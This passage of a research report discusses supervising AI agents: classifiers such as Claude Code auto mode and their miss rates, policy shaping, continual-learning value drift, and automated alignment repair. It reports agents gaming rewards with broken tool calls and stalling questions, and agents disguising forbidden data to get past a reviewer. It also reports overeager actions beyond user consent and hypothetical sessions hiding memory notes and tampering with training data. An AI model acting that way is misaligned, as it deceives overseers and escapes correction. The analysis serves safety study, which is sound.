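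### Who chooses the values and what happens when they conflict

The superego agent gives users more say by letting them write a constitution, copy one from a shared library or adapt somebody else's. However, Watson and colleagues provide the floor, drawing on a safety initiative that involves one of them. Users who copy a constitution without reading it also leave part of the choice to its author, although the floor still applies.

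Policy shaping uses attributes defined in the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, whose annotators decided which actions had them. The operator chooses which attributes to target, in which direction and how strongly. Shaping works better for some attributes than others, since the fairness classifier caught only 67% of unfair actions. When Mujtaba and colleagues reversed the direction, the deception score of the agent with the artificial conscience rose from 98 to 162, slightly above that of the unshaped agent trained only for points. They present reversal as useful where earlier training instilled the wrong values, but whoever controls the setting can also use it to make a well-behaved agent worse.

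Both methods handle conflicts between values crudely. In the scene with the wounded man, leaving him alive means stealing from him. Suppose the operator targets killing and stealing together, and the stealing classifier gives killing him a score of 0 and robbing him a score of 2. The two classifiers then cancel each other out, so even at $\alpha=1$ the agent would choose each action with a probability of 0.5. Mujtaba and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a limitation.

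Steering an agent toward one value can also make it violate another more often. In the games, lying is often an alternative to violence, and agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more. In some scenes every available action violates some value, so even a perfect classifier could only steer the agent toward the least bad one.

When rules conflict, the superego agent can block every version of an action. Suppose one level 5 rule requires the food bank to name everyone who makes a large donation, and another forbids publishing donors' names. Any post about a large donation breaks one of them. Watson and colleagues say the system should ask the user about serious conflicts, but their published algorithm checks for broken level 5 rules first, so it would block every such post without asking.

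Watson and colleagues also propose, but have not yet tested, giving each constitution a weight and having the agent minimise the total of weight times severity. In the games, a weight of 100 for killing and 1 for theft would settle the case of the wounded man, but somebody would still have to choose the weights.

Adding more constitutions doesn't necessarily add more values. When the researchers loaded 28 constitutions for planning a picnic, the agent used only a few and justified its choices by citing "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that didn't exist.

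### Error rates from coding agents

Developers of coding agents released similar checks in 2026 and measured them on real work. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks the user to approve commands and file changes. Users approve 93% of these requests, and many stop reading them carefully. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes replacing most of these approvals with a classifier that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

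The classifier has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the same model considers the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

| What Anthropic measured | Quick check alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
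| Attempts to leak data missed, out of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An agent's action is overeager when the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. With only 52 examples, a measured miss rate of 17% is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a request to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. This kind of mistake is harder to fix with a longer list of forbidden actions, because the same action may be fine when the user has asked for it.

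Anthropic later made the classifier the default for several of its plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Willison explains that each tester saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests for approval. The result is good evidence that people who approve commands all day miss obvious dangers. But Anthropic ran the test on its own product, and paid testers may have been less careful than people protecting their own files.

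Auto mode did much worse in a harder test. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study of 128 scenarios that varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage an action could do. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions it should have stopped and blocked 19.8% of those it should have allowed. Even counting only the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70.3% of those it should have stopped. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so these rates aren't estimates for ordinary work, and another Claude model did most of the labelling. Still, the results fit Anthropic's finding that the classifier has difficulty judging consent.

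OpenAI released a comparable system for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions that would cross the boundary of Codex's restricted workspace. This reviewer approves around 99% of them, but that figure doesn't show how many of the approvals were right. A company or an individual user can change the reviewer's policy, according to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the feature.

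These systems also provide evidence on what a supervisor should read, which the trading simulations left open. Watson and colleagues want the superego agent to read the agent's reasoning so that it can notice a bad plan early. Anthropic shows its classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, removing the agent's own messages and tool results. Adding these back made the classifier worse on overeager actions, perhaps because the agent's explanations made them sound reasonable. OpenAI shows its reviewer the agent's visible messages and tool results but not its private reasoning. Even without the agent's explanations, a supervisor from the same model family may share the agent's blind spots.

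### The cost of checking and the harmless work lost

A superego agent makes at least one extra language model call for each plan it checks. Watson and colleagues warn that several layers of checks can greatly increase cost and delay, but they give no measurements. Policy shaping needs much less computation to run because its classifiers are small, and Mujtaba and colleagues ran all their experiments on one graphics processor. However, it takes more work to extend, since each new attribute needs labelled examples and a new classifier, while a new rule for the superego agent needs only a few sentences.

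Anthropic's two-stage classifier is a sensible compromise. Only the 8.5% of harmless actions that the quick check flags need the slower reasoning. The agent can read files and edit most files inside the project without going through the classifier.

Small error rates add up over long sessions. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and each decision is independent, the chance of at least one mistaken block in 200 actions is

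$$1-0.996^{200}\approx 55\%.$$

Anthropic limits the damage from mistaken blocks by telling the agent why its action was blocked, so it can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks a person. A mistaken block therefore usually requires one extra attempt instead of ending the whole task.

Counts of blocked actions need the same care as counts of approved ones. The software company Gusto found a block in roughly 10% of sessions, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), Anthropic's collection of customer stories. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions each would include a block even if the agent never tried anything dangerous. Gusto would have to review the blocked actions to know how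 many of the blocks were mistakes.

Customers also leave some decisions to people. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, checks the agent's reviews of colleagues' code before sending them. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set the classifier not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

Checking actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over many steps. In 2026, when OpenAI restored limited internal use of a model designed for long tasks, it monitored sequences of actions.

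### Filtering outputs without changing dispositions

A disposition is what an agent tends to do in a given situation, including when nobody corrects it. None of these systems changes the agent's weights. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that the superego agent does not change the inner agent's goals. With policy shaping, this follows from the formula, since setting $\alpha$ to 0 restores the original agent exactly.

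When a supervisor model blocks an action, the reason for the block enters the agent's context, so the agent may avoid similar actions until the operator clears that context.

Strong supervision can also hide differences between agents. Without shaping, the agent trained for points committed 162 violations, compared with 106 for the agent trained with an artificial conscience. At $\alpha=0.8$, both averaged 96.4 violations and earned almost the same number of points. An operator who saw only the supervised results could not tell which agent had learned to behave better, and so would not know which one would commit more violations if the supervision were relaxed.

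The drafts that a supervisor corrects can reveal such differences. If the food bank's supervisor removes exaggerated claims from 40 of the agent's 100 posts in March and 40 of 100 in April, the public feed is honest in both months, but the agent exaggerates as often in April as in March.

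## Retraining an agent's character while it is in use

A supervisor model can correct an agent's posts, but it can't change the agent's habits. Retraining the agent could, though developers usually don't update a model's weights after release. Some researchers expect them to start doing so, because an agent that learned from each week's work would be more useful. They argue that if an agent keeps changing as it works, its developer may have to keep training its values too.

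Aether, a research group, makes this case in "Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents", a 2026 series of posts on the forum LessWrong. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways an agent's values could change in use. The agent could learn bad habits on the job, reorganise its values by reflecting on them, or pick up other agents' values through shared memory. Much of this is a forecast, as the next post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, describes continual learning as a capability that "largely doesn't exist yet" in language models.

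### Bad habits from the job

Before release, a developer chooses the training tasks and can remove any that reward cheating. Once an agent learns from its work, its customers choose the tasks, and training rewards whatever counts as doing the job well. Aether compares such an agent to a person who bills by the hour and becomes less honest about how they spend their time. El and Zou's models also became somewhat less honest when they were retrained on the choices of simulated customers.

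Retraining may also change how an agent behaves outside its job. Researchers call it "emergent misalignment" when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere, and nobody can reliably predict when this will happen. A developer who retrained the food bank's agent on donations could therefore cause bad behaviour in its other tasks as well as extra appeals. Aether's example of a poor incentive comes from a 2026 experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

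Aether doesn't think every job will reward misconduct, and is cautiously optimistic that better character training will make a model's character harder to override. How much an agent can change also depends on what its updates can modify. A saved note can change an agent less than an unlimited series of weight updates can.

### Reflection that reorganises values

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, describes another kind of change in *Value systematization*. An agent systematises its values when it comes to treat them as special cases of a simpler and broader value. His main human example is utilitarianism, where people who start with ordinary moral intuitions end up caring mainly about maximising welfare. The new value has to be simple but preserve enough of the old ones for the agent to accept it.

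Suppose the food bank's agent values accuracy, consent and politeness to donors. It might come to treat all three as ways of protecting the food bank's reputation. Its posts would look the same in most weeks. But if donated fish made people ill, the agent would have a reason to stay silent to protect that reputation, even though accuracy would call for a warning.

Ngo worries that an AI that values curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might systematise these values into a goal of gaining power. Other combinations could turn out well. For example, valuing human morality and cooperation with other AIs could become general benevolence. He thinks the outcome would be hard to predict or detect.

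Ngo also describes the opposite process, value concretisation, in which a value becomes narrower. An AI might learn to value resources and then undergo further training in which money is the only resource. Valuing money would earn just as much reward, and if that value were simpler, the broader one might disappear. This process might lead to something like the intrinsification described in Section 1, although his example is hypothetical.

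Aether expects agents to reflect on their goals because working out how to achieve a goal often means asking whether a subgoal is worth pursuing. Instructions to be both helpful and harmless will sometimes conflict, and the agent will have to decide which matters more. Developers may also encourage reflection. Anthropic says in its constitution for Claude, a document describing the character it wants the model to have, that it hopes Claude will endorse its core values after reflecting on them. An agent with lasting memory could then save its conclusions and act on them for months.

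The evidence for this is thin. Ngo knew of no AI that had systematised even its beliefs at a high level, and he expects early advanced systems to be under less pressure towards simple values than people are, because their networks have fewer limits on size and data. Aether acknowledges that agents may reflect only on their strategies, or may reflect on their values and keep them. It proposes training a model to pursue different goals in different settings, then putting it in a situation where the goals conflict to see whether it drops one, balances them or invents a broader one.

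### Values that spread through memory

In Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, Alex Mallen describes how a rare value could become common. His example is an AI that occasionally objects to how its developer treats AI systems. In most sessions it does little about this, but now and then it leaves a note in a shared memory that people can't read, encouraging later sessions to care more. If the concern grows strong enough, a later session may secretly tamper with the training data for the next model.

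The argument is that selection makes influence-seeking values more likely to spread. A session that aims for long-term influence has a reason to give later sessions the same aim, while a session that aims only to finish a spreadsheet has none. Mallen thinks many influence-seeking values are dangerous.

Whether a value spreads would depend on how many sessions read each note. Suppose 50 sessions read one, and 4% of them write a similar note. Each note then leads to two more on average, so the value spreads. If the operator clears the memory more often and only 20 sessions read each note, the average falls to 0.8 and the value dies out. (These numbers are invented.)

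A commenter on Mallen's Alignment Forum post expects selection among text memories to be weaker and more benign than selection in reinforcement learning. The commenter argues that if training didn't produce power-seeking values, later use is very unlikely to, but adds that this is less reassuring if the developer worked hard to prevent such values during training and did nothing about them afterwards. That may be the usual situation, since Mallen knew of no leading AI company that had mentioned this kind of risk in its safety policy.

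Mallen calls the risk speculative and says there are no clear examples yet. The closest case Aether cites is "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuaded users to post text that would make the same character appear in other people's chats. That text spread only because people carried it from one chat to another, but agents with a shared memory could pass it on without human help.

Mallen recommends using several separate memories, deleting them periodically and checking the agent with a copy that can't read them. The last measure would also protect a mentor from the misleading records that affected models in the trading simulation. However, a monitor without the agent's memory may not understand the agent's actions well enough to spot a bad one.

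### A small dose of character training every day

Aether suggests that developers could require character training to continue during deployment, for example by giving a model a small amount each day before returning it to service. It cites Jackson and others for a similar protocol, evidently meaning *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, which describes the retraining on live user interactions mentioned in Section 1.

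Cursor bases the model's rewards on users' reactions and tests each new version before releasing it. In a comparison on live users, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Frequent retraining can therefore work in a commercial product. Cursor did not report any character training or measure any trait such as honesty, so Aether's proposal remains untested.

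The model also learned two ways to avoid bad rewards. Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Section 7 recommended that agents ask for help, but this model did so to avoid penalties, which made it less useful. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the model was editing less.

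Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark, so each attempt to fool them serves as a bug report. This argument is reasonable for programmers, who notice when their code doesn't change, but less reassuring for the shop in Section 5, where a customer who gets an unnecessary refund has no reason to complain.

The closest test of repeated alignment training is in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026). The researchers took models that had already had safety training and trained them further on 60,000 samples of chemistry teaching material. Attempts to get past the models' safety training succeeded about 2% of the time before this further training and 20% to 60% of the time afterwards, depending on the model. When the researchers mixed in 3,000 of the original safety samples, less than 5% of the total, the rate returned to about 2%. Scores on tests of the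 models' values also fell without the safety samples and mostly recovered with them.

The models that had learned their values from the start of training kept an advantage on the value tests, but they lost their resistance to attacks much as the others did. Even models with a good character at release therefore needed maintenance later.

This is encouraging for Aether's proposal, because a small dose had a large effect. But the chemistry material only eroded the models' safety training and didn't reward them for behaving unsafely. An agent retrained on donations might earn more each time it exaggerated, so the honesty samples would have to counteract that reward every day. The researchers also tested only one period of further training, not hundreds of daily ones.

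### Limiting how far an agent can move

Instead of correcting values after they shift, a developer can restrict each update. *Beyond Static Models* (2026) calls the general approach "continual alignment" and describes training that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}=\mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{\text{pref}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{R}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{<t})-\gamma\,\mathcal{M}_{<t}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^{(t)}_{\text{pref}}$ measures how poorly the model meets current preferences, and $\mathcal{R}$ measures how far its policy $\pi_\theta$ has moved from earlier, approved behaviour. The optional term $\mathcal{M}_{<t}$ rewards the model for using a record of past preferences. A larger $\lambda$ penalizes change more heavily.

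How far repeated training moves an agent depends heavily on which earlier version the developer uses as the anchor. Suppose a single number describes how pushy the food bank's agent is, from 0 at release to 1, the level that would raise the most money. Each round of training chooses the value $x$ that minimises $(x-1)^2+3(x-a)^2$, where $a$ is the anchor. If the anchor is always the released version, $a=0$ and the agent stays at 0.25 however often it trains. If the anchor is the previous version, the agent moves to 0.25, then to about 0.44, and reaches 0.94 after ten rounds, even though no single update is larger than the first.

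Aether suggests a limit that applies while the agent is writing. A developer would keep the released model and measure how much the updated agent's choices differ from it, using Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Suppose the updated agent would write an appeal 90% of the time and the released model 60% of the time. The divergence for that choice is

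$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.33\text{ bits}.$$

With a limit of 10 bits, the released model would take over after about 30 such choices. Aether hopes training under this limit would teach the agent to differ only where its experience matters most, but is unsure whether the idea is among the most promising.

Limits on updates can also block useful ones. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) points out that a check that rejects every update will have a perfect safety record but prevent the agent from learning anything. It recommends counting both the useful and the harmful updates that get through.

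### Updates that people can read

Aether would prefer agents to save what they learn as text. In prompt optimisation, for example, one model reads another's answers and the rewards they earned, then writes a better system prompt. If the food bank's agent learned this way, the manager might find the line "Stories about hungry children raise the most money" and delete it. She couldn't find and delete a change spread across billions of weights. However, the researchers who proposed the method acknowledge that it performs worse than reinforcement learning on the weights.

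Storing an agent's personality in a text file has its own weaknesses. An agent can easily copy the file and start another agent with it, whereas it would have to steal its weights to copy them. Mallen warns that agents could also hide messages in text that looks harmless. Being able to read the file helps only if someone does. The operator of the agent that attacked Shambaugh had its whole persona in a text file, and the attack still happened.

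Aether also warns against letting the agent learn from its monitor's scores, because this would train it to get past the monitor. A learning algorithm could instead skip updates on any output the monitor rejects. Using a supervisor's corrections as training material, as suggested in Section 1, could likewise train the agent to get past that supervisor, so a developer who did this would need another supervisor whose verdicts never reach the agent.

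### Persona vectors

A developer with access to a model's internal workings can also look for changes in character there. Anthropic's 2025 research on persona vectors starts with a trait, such as flattery, and prompts the model to show it in some answers and avoid it in others. Researchers then average the model's activations, the numbers its network computes while answering, over each group. If $\bar h_{+}$ is the average with the trait and $\bar h_{-}$ the average without it, the persona vector $v$ and the score $s$ of a new answer with activations $h$ are

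$$v=\bar h_{+}-\bar h_{-},\qquad s=\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

A higher score means the activations lean more towards the trait. A developer could give every new version of the food bank's agent the same questions and investigate any rise in its flattery score. The researchers used the vectors to track evil, flattery and made-up facts in two small open models, and to identify training data likely to increase them.

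The vectors can also limit a change while it is happening. In preventative steering, the developer adds the vector for an unwanted trait to the model's activations during training and removes it afterwards. This works because flattering training data, for example, pushes the weights towards flattery only while the model is less flattering than the data. If the added vector supplies the flattery, training changes the weights less.

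In a preliminary check, preventative steering did not appear to damage a model trained on harmless data. The researchers trained the model on correct medical answers while steering with the vector for evil. It scored 72.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 72.4 before training and 68.8 after training without steering. Medical mistakes fell from 12% to 4% with or without steering.

Both uses require someone to name the trait in advance. A vector for flattery might not reveal that the agent had started to treat every week as a fundraising week. The vectors may also become less accurate as the weights change, so a developer would have to recalculate them periodically.

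### Why a test before release says less

Safety tests before release work best when the model people use is the model the developer tested. Chan, in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, notes that many methods of evaluation and alignment assume a single model that doesn't change. At one version every five hours, Cursor would release about 1,750 versions of its model in a year. If each update had a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault that the tests missed, the chance of at least one in a year would be

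$$1-0.999^{1750}\approx 83\%.$$

Developers can test every version, as Cursor does, but a thorough safety audit takes more work than checking that the model still writes working code.

Memory causes a different difficulty. Mallen argues that a developer could fill a test memory with as much text as an agent would collect in a year, but couldn't easily reproduce how the text got there. In a real memory, each note depends on earlier notes and on what the agent did because of them. The service agent in Section 5 was stable for 60 rounds before its safety collapsed, so it would have passed a 50-round test. Shao and colleagues also found safety problems in models that changed their own weights through self-training.

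Several researchers therefore want to test how an agent changes over time. According to *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, a fixed test set measures a robot's performance at one moment but shows little about how the robot adapts. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends varying the order of events, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. A tester could run one copy of the food bank's agent through a winter appeal followed by a volunteer shortage, and another through the same events in reverse order. If the two copies then wrote different posts from the same weekly list, the difference would be due to the order of events or to chance.

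According to Aether's summary, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose collecting many such histories in controlled environments and training another model to forecast how an agent will behave after given experiences. They acknowledge that this might fail if small differences in experience lead to large differences in behaviour. No finite number of test runs could rule that out.

### Automated repair of ten failures

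Frequent retraining would require fixes faster than human researchers usually produce them. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that reduced problems such as flattery and political bias in other models by training them further. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) went further, addressing ten kinds of failure, including deception, privacy violations and following instructions hidden in data.

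For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model with two to seven billion weights. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, received the model's scores and shared them with the other agents. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

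The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that training had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}.$$

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.9 would score 0.75. The researchers combined scores from three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. A method that scored 0.75 on two benchmarks and 0 on a third would get 0 overall, rather than the 0.5 given by an ordinary average. This mattered because methods tuned on a single benchmark didn't generalise.

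Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the best methods reduced all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times the size. In conversations generated by Petri, a tool that invents scenarios to draw out misbehaviour, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in almost every comparison.

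After the repairs, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged general ability, but the tests were too small to detect moderate losses. The instruction-following test would usually have detected only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. An agent that becomes more honest but follows its system prompt less closely may not be an improvement for its operator.

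### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had published on at least one of the failures. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, but the conditions were very different.

| | Automated researchers | Human researchers |
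|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | Up to 48 hours | Up to eight hours |
| Methods tested | About 150 per failure | 30 across seven failures |
| Chance to improve a method after seeing its score | Yes | No |
| Approximate cost per hour | $4 per agent | $150 per person |

The best of 150 noisy scores will also be too high on average. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance moved each score by about three points, the highest would exceed the true value by around eight points. The agents' leading methods still beat the untrained models on the unseen benchmark, which suggests that their gains were not all due to chance.

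In Anthropic's example, which concerns deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human researchers closed 20%. But the 85% averages the best method from each run, while the 20% averages all six people's proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues don't treat the results as a direct comparison. They suggest that people should choose what to measure, agents should search for methods, and people should refine the most promising ones.

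Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference to the results, based on 30 runs with such an idea and 30 without. Both groups had access to the same published research, though, so this doesn't show that the agents could have managed without human work.

Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, they retrained the same model, hoping for a higher score by chance, but some agents tried to disguise forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. But the reviewer and the later monitor were the same model as the agents, so they may have shared some blind spots, as Seymour Cash and Claudius did.

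In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired a version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and about 2,400 training examples, it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The result shows that a weaker model can improve a stronger one as measured by Petri. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score, whereas Petri had been an independent test in the main experiments, so 65% probably overstates how close the two versions are in ordinary use.

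All of these models were laboratory copies with known faults and ready-made tests. Chen and colleagues didn't repair an agent that had been in use for months or check whether the repairs would survive extensive training on other tasks. The chemistry experiment gives reason to doubt that the repairs would last without regular maintenance.

### What a mentor passes on

A mentor that trains its pupil may also pass on its own faults. If a mentor model writes sample posts for the food bank and exaggerates a little in each, the pupil will learn to exaggerate. A careful person could catch the exaggeration by reading the samples, but research on subliminal learning suggests that reading them doesn't always reveal the faults they pass on.

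In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a copy of the original model on the lists. The copy then named owls as its favourite animal far more often, although nothing in its training data mentioned them. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

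A short calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Let both models start with weights $\theta_0$, and let the teacher's special training move it by a small amount $\varepsilon\Delta$. On any set of inputs, this changes the teacher's outputs by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$, where $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights. If the pupil takes one small training step to reduce its squared distance from the teacher's outputs, its weights move in the direction $\varepsilon J^{\top}J\Delta$. The component of this movement along the teacher's own change is proportional to

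$$\varepsilon\,\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\varepsilon\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0.$$

This can't be negative, whatever the inputs are about. So, to a first approximation, copying the teacher on number lists moves the pupil towards the teacher in general, or at worst not at all. The argument doesn't apply to a pupil with a different starting point, because its $J$ is different.

A developer can avoid this problem by using a mentor from another model family, which might also reduce the shared blind spots described in Section 8. But the agent could still learn the mentor's visible mistakes.

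Chen and colleagues were stricter and forbade their agents from training a model on the agents' own answers or those of any more capable model. The agents still found repairs for all ten failures, so a mentor can evidently help a model without giving it answers to copy. Of the agents' methods, 74% used text that the target model had written. To reduce flattery, for example, they adjusted the model's activations so that it flattered less, then trained it on the resulting answers.

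A mentor can still pass on errors through its judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both invented the Petri scenarios and graded the answers, so a kind of flattery that it didn't recognise wouldn't have lowered a method's score. Training on a pupil's own text isn't necessarily safe either. Chen and colleagues cite *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) for evidence that training a model to behave consistently can reinforce bad tendencies it already has.

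Human trainers pass on errors too, as OpenAI found when it trained ChatGPT on its users' approval. The objection that mentors pass on their errors is strongest when the mentor writes the training examples, grades the results and shares a base model with the agent. A developer could measure the damage by retraining two copies of an agent, one with a mentor from the same model family and one with a mentor from a different family, and comparing them on traits that neither mentor was trying to change.
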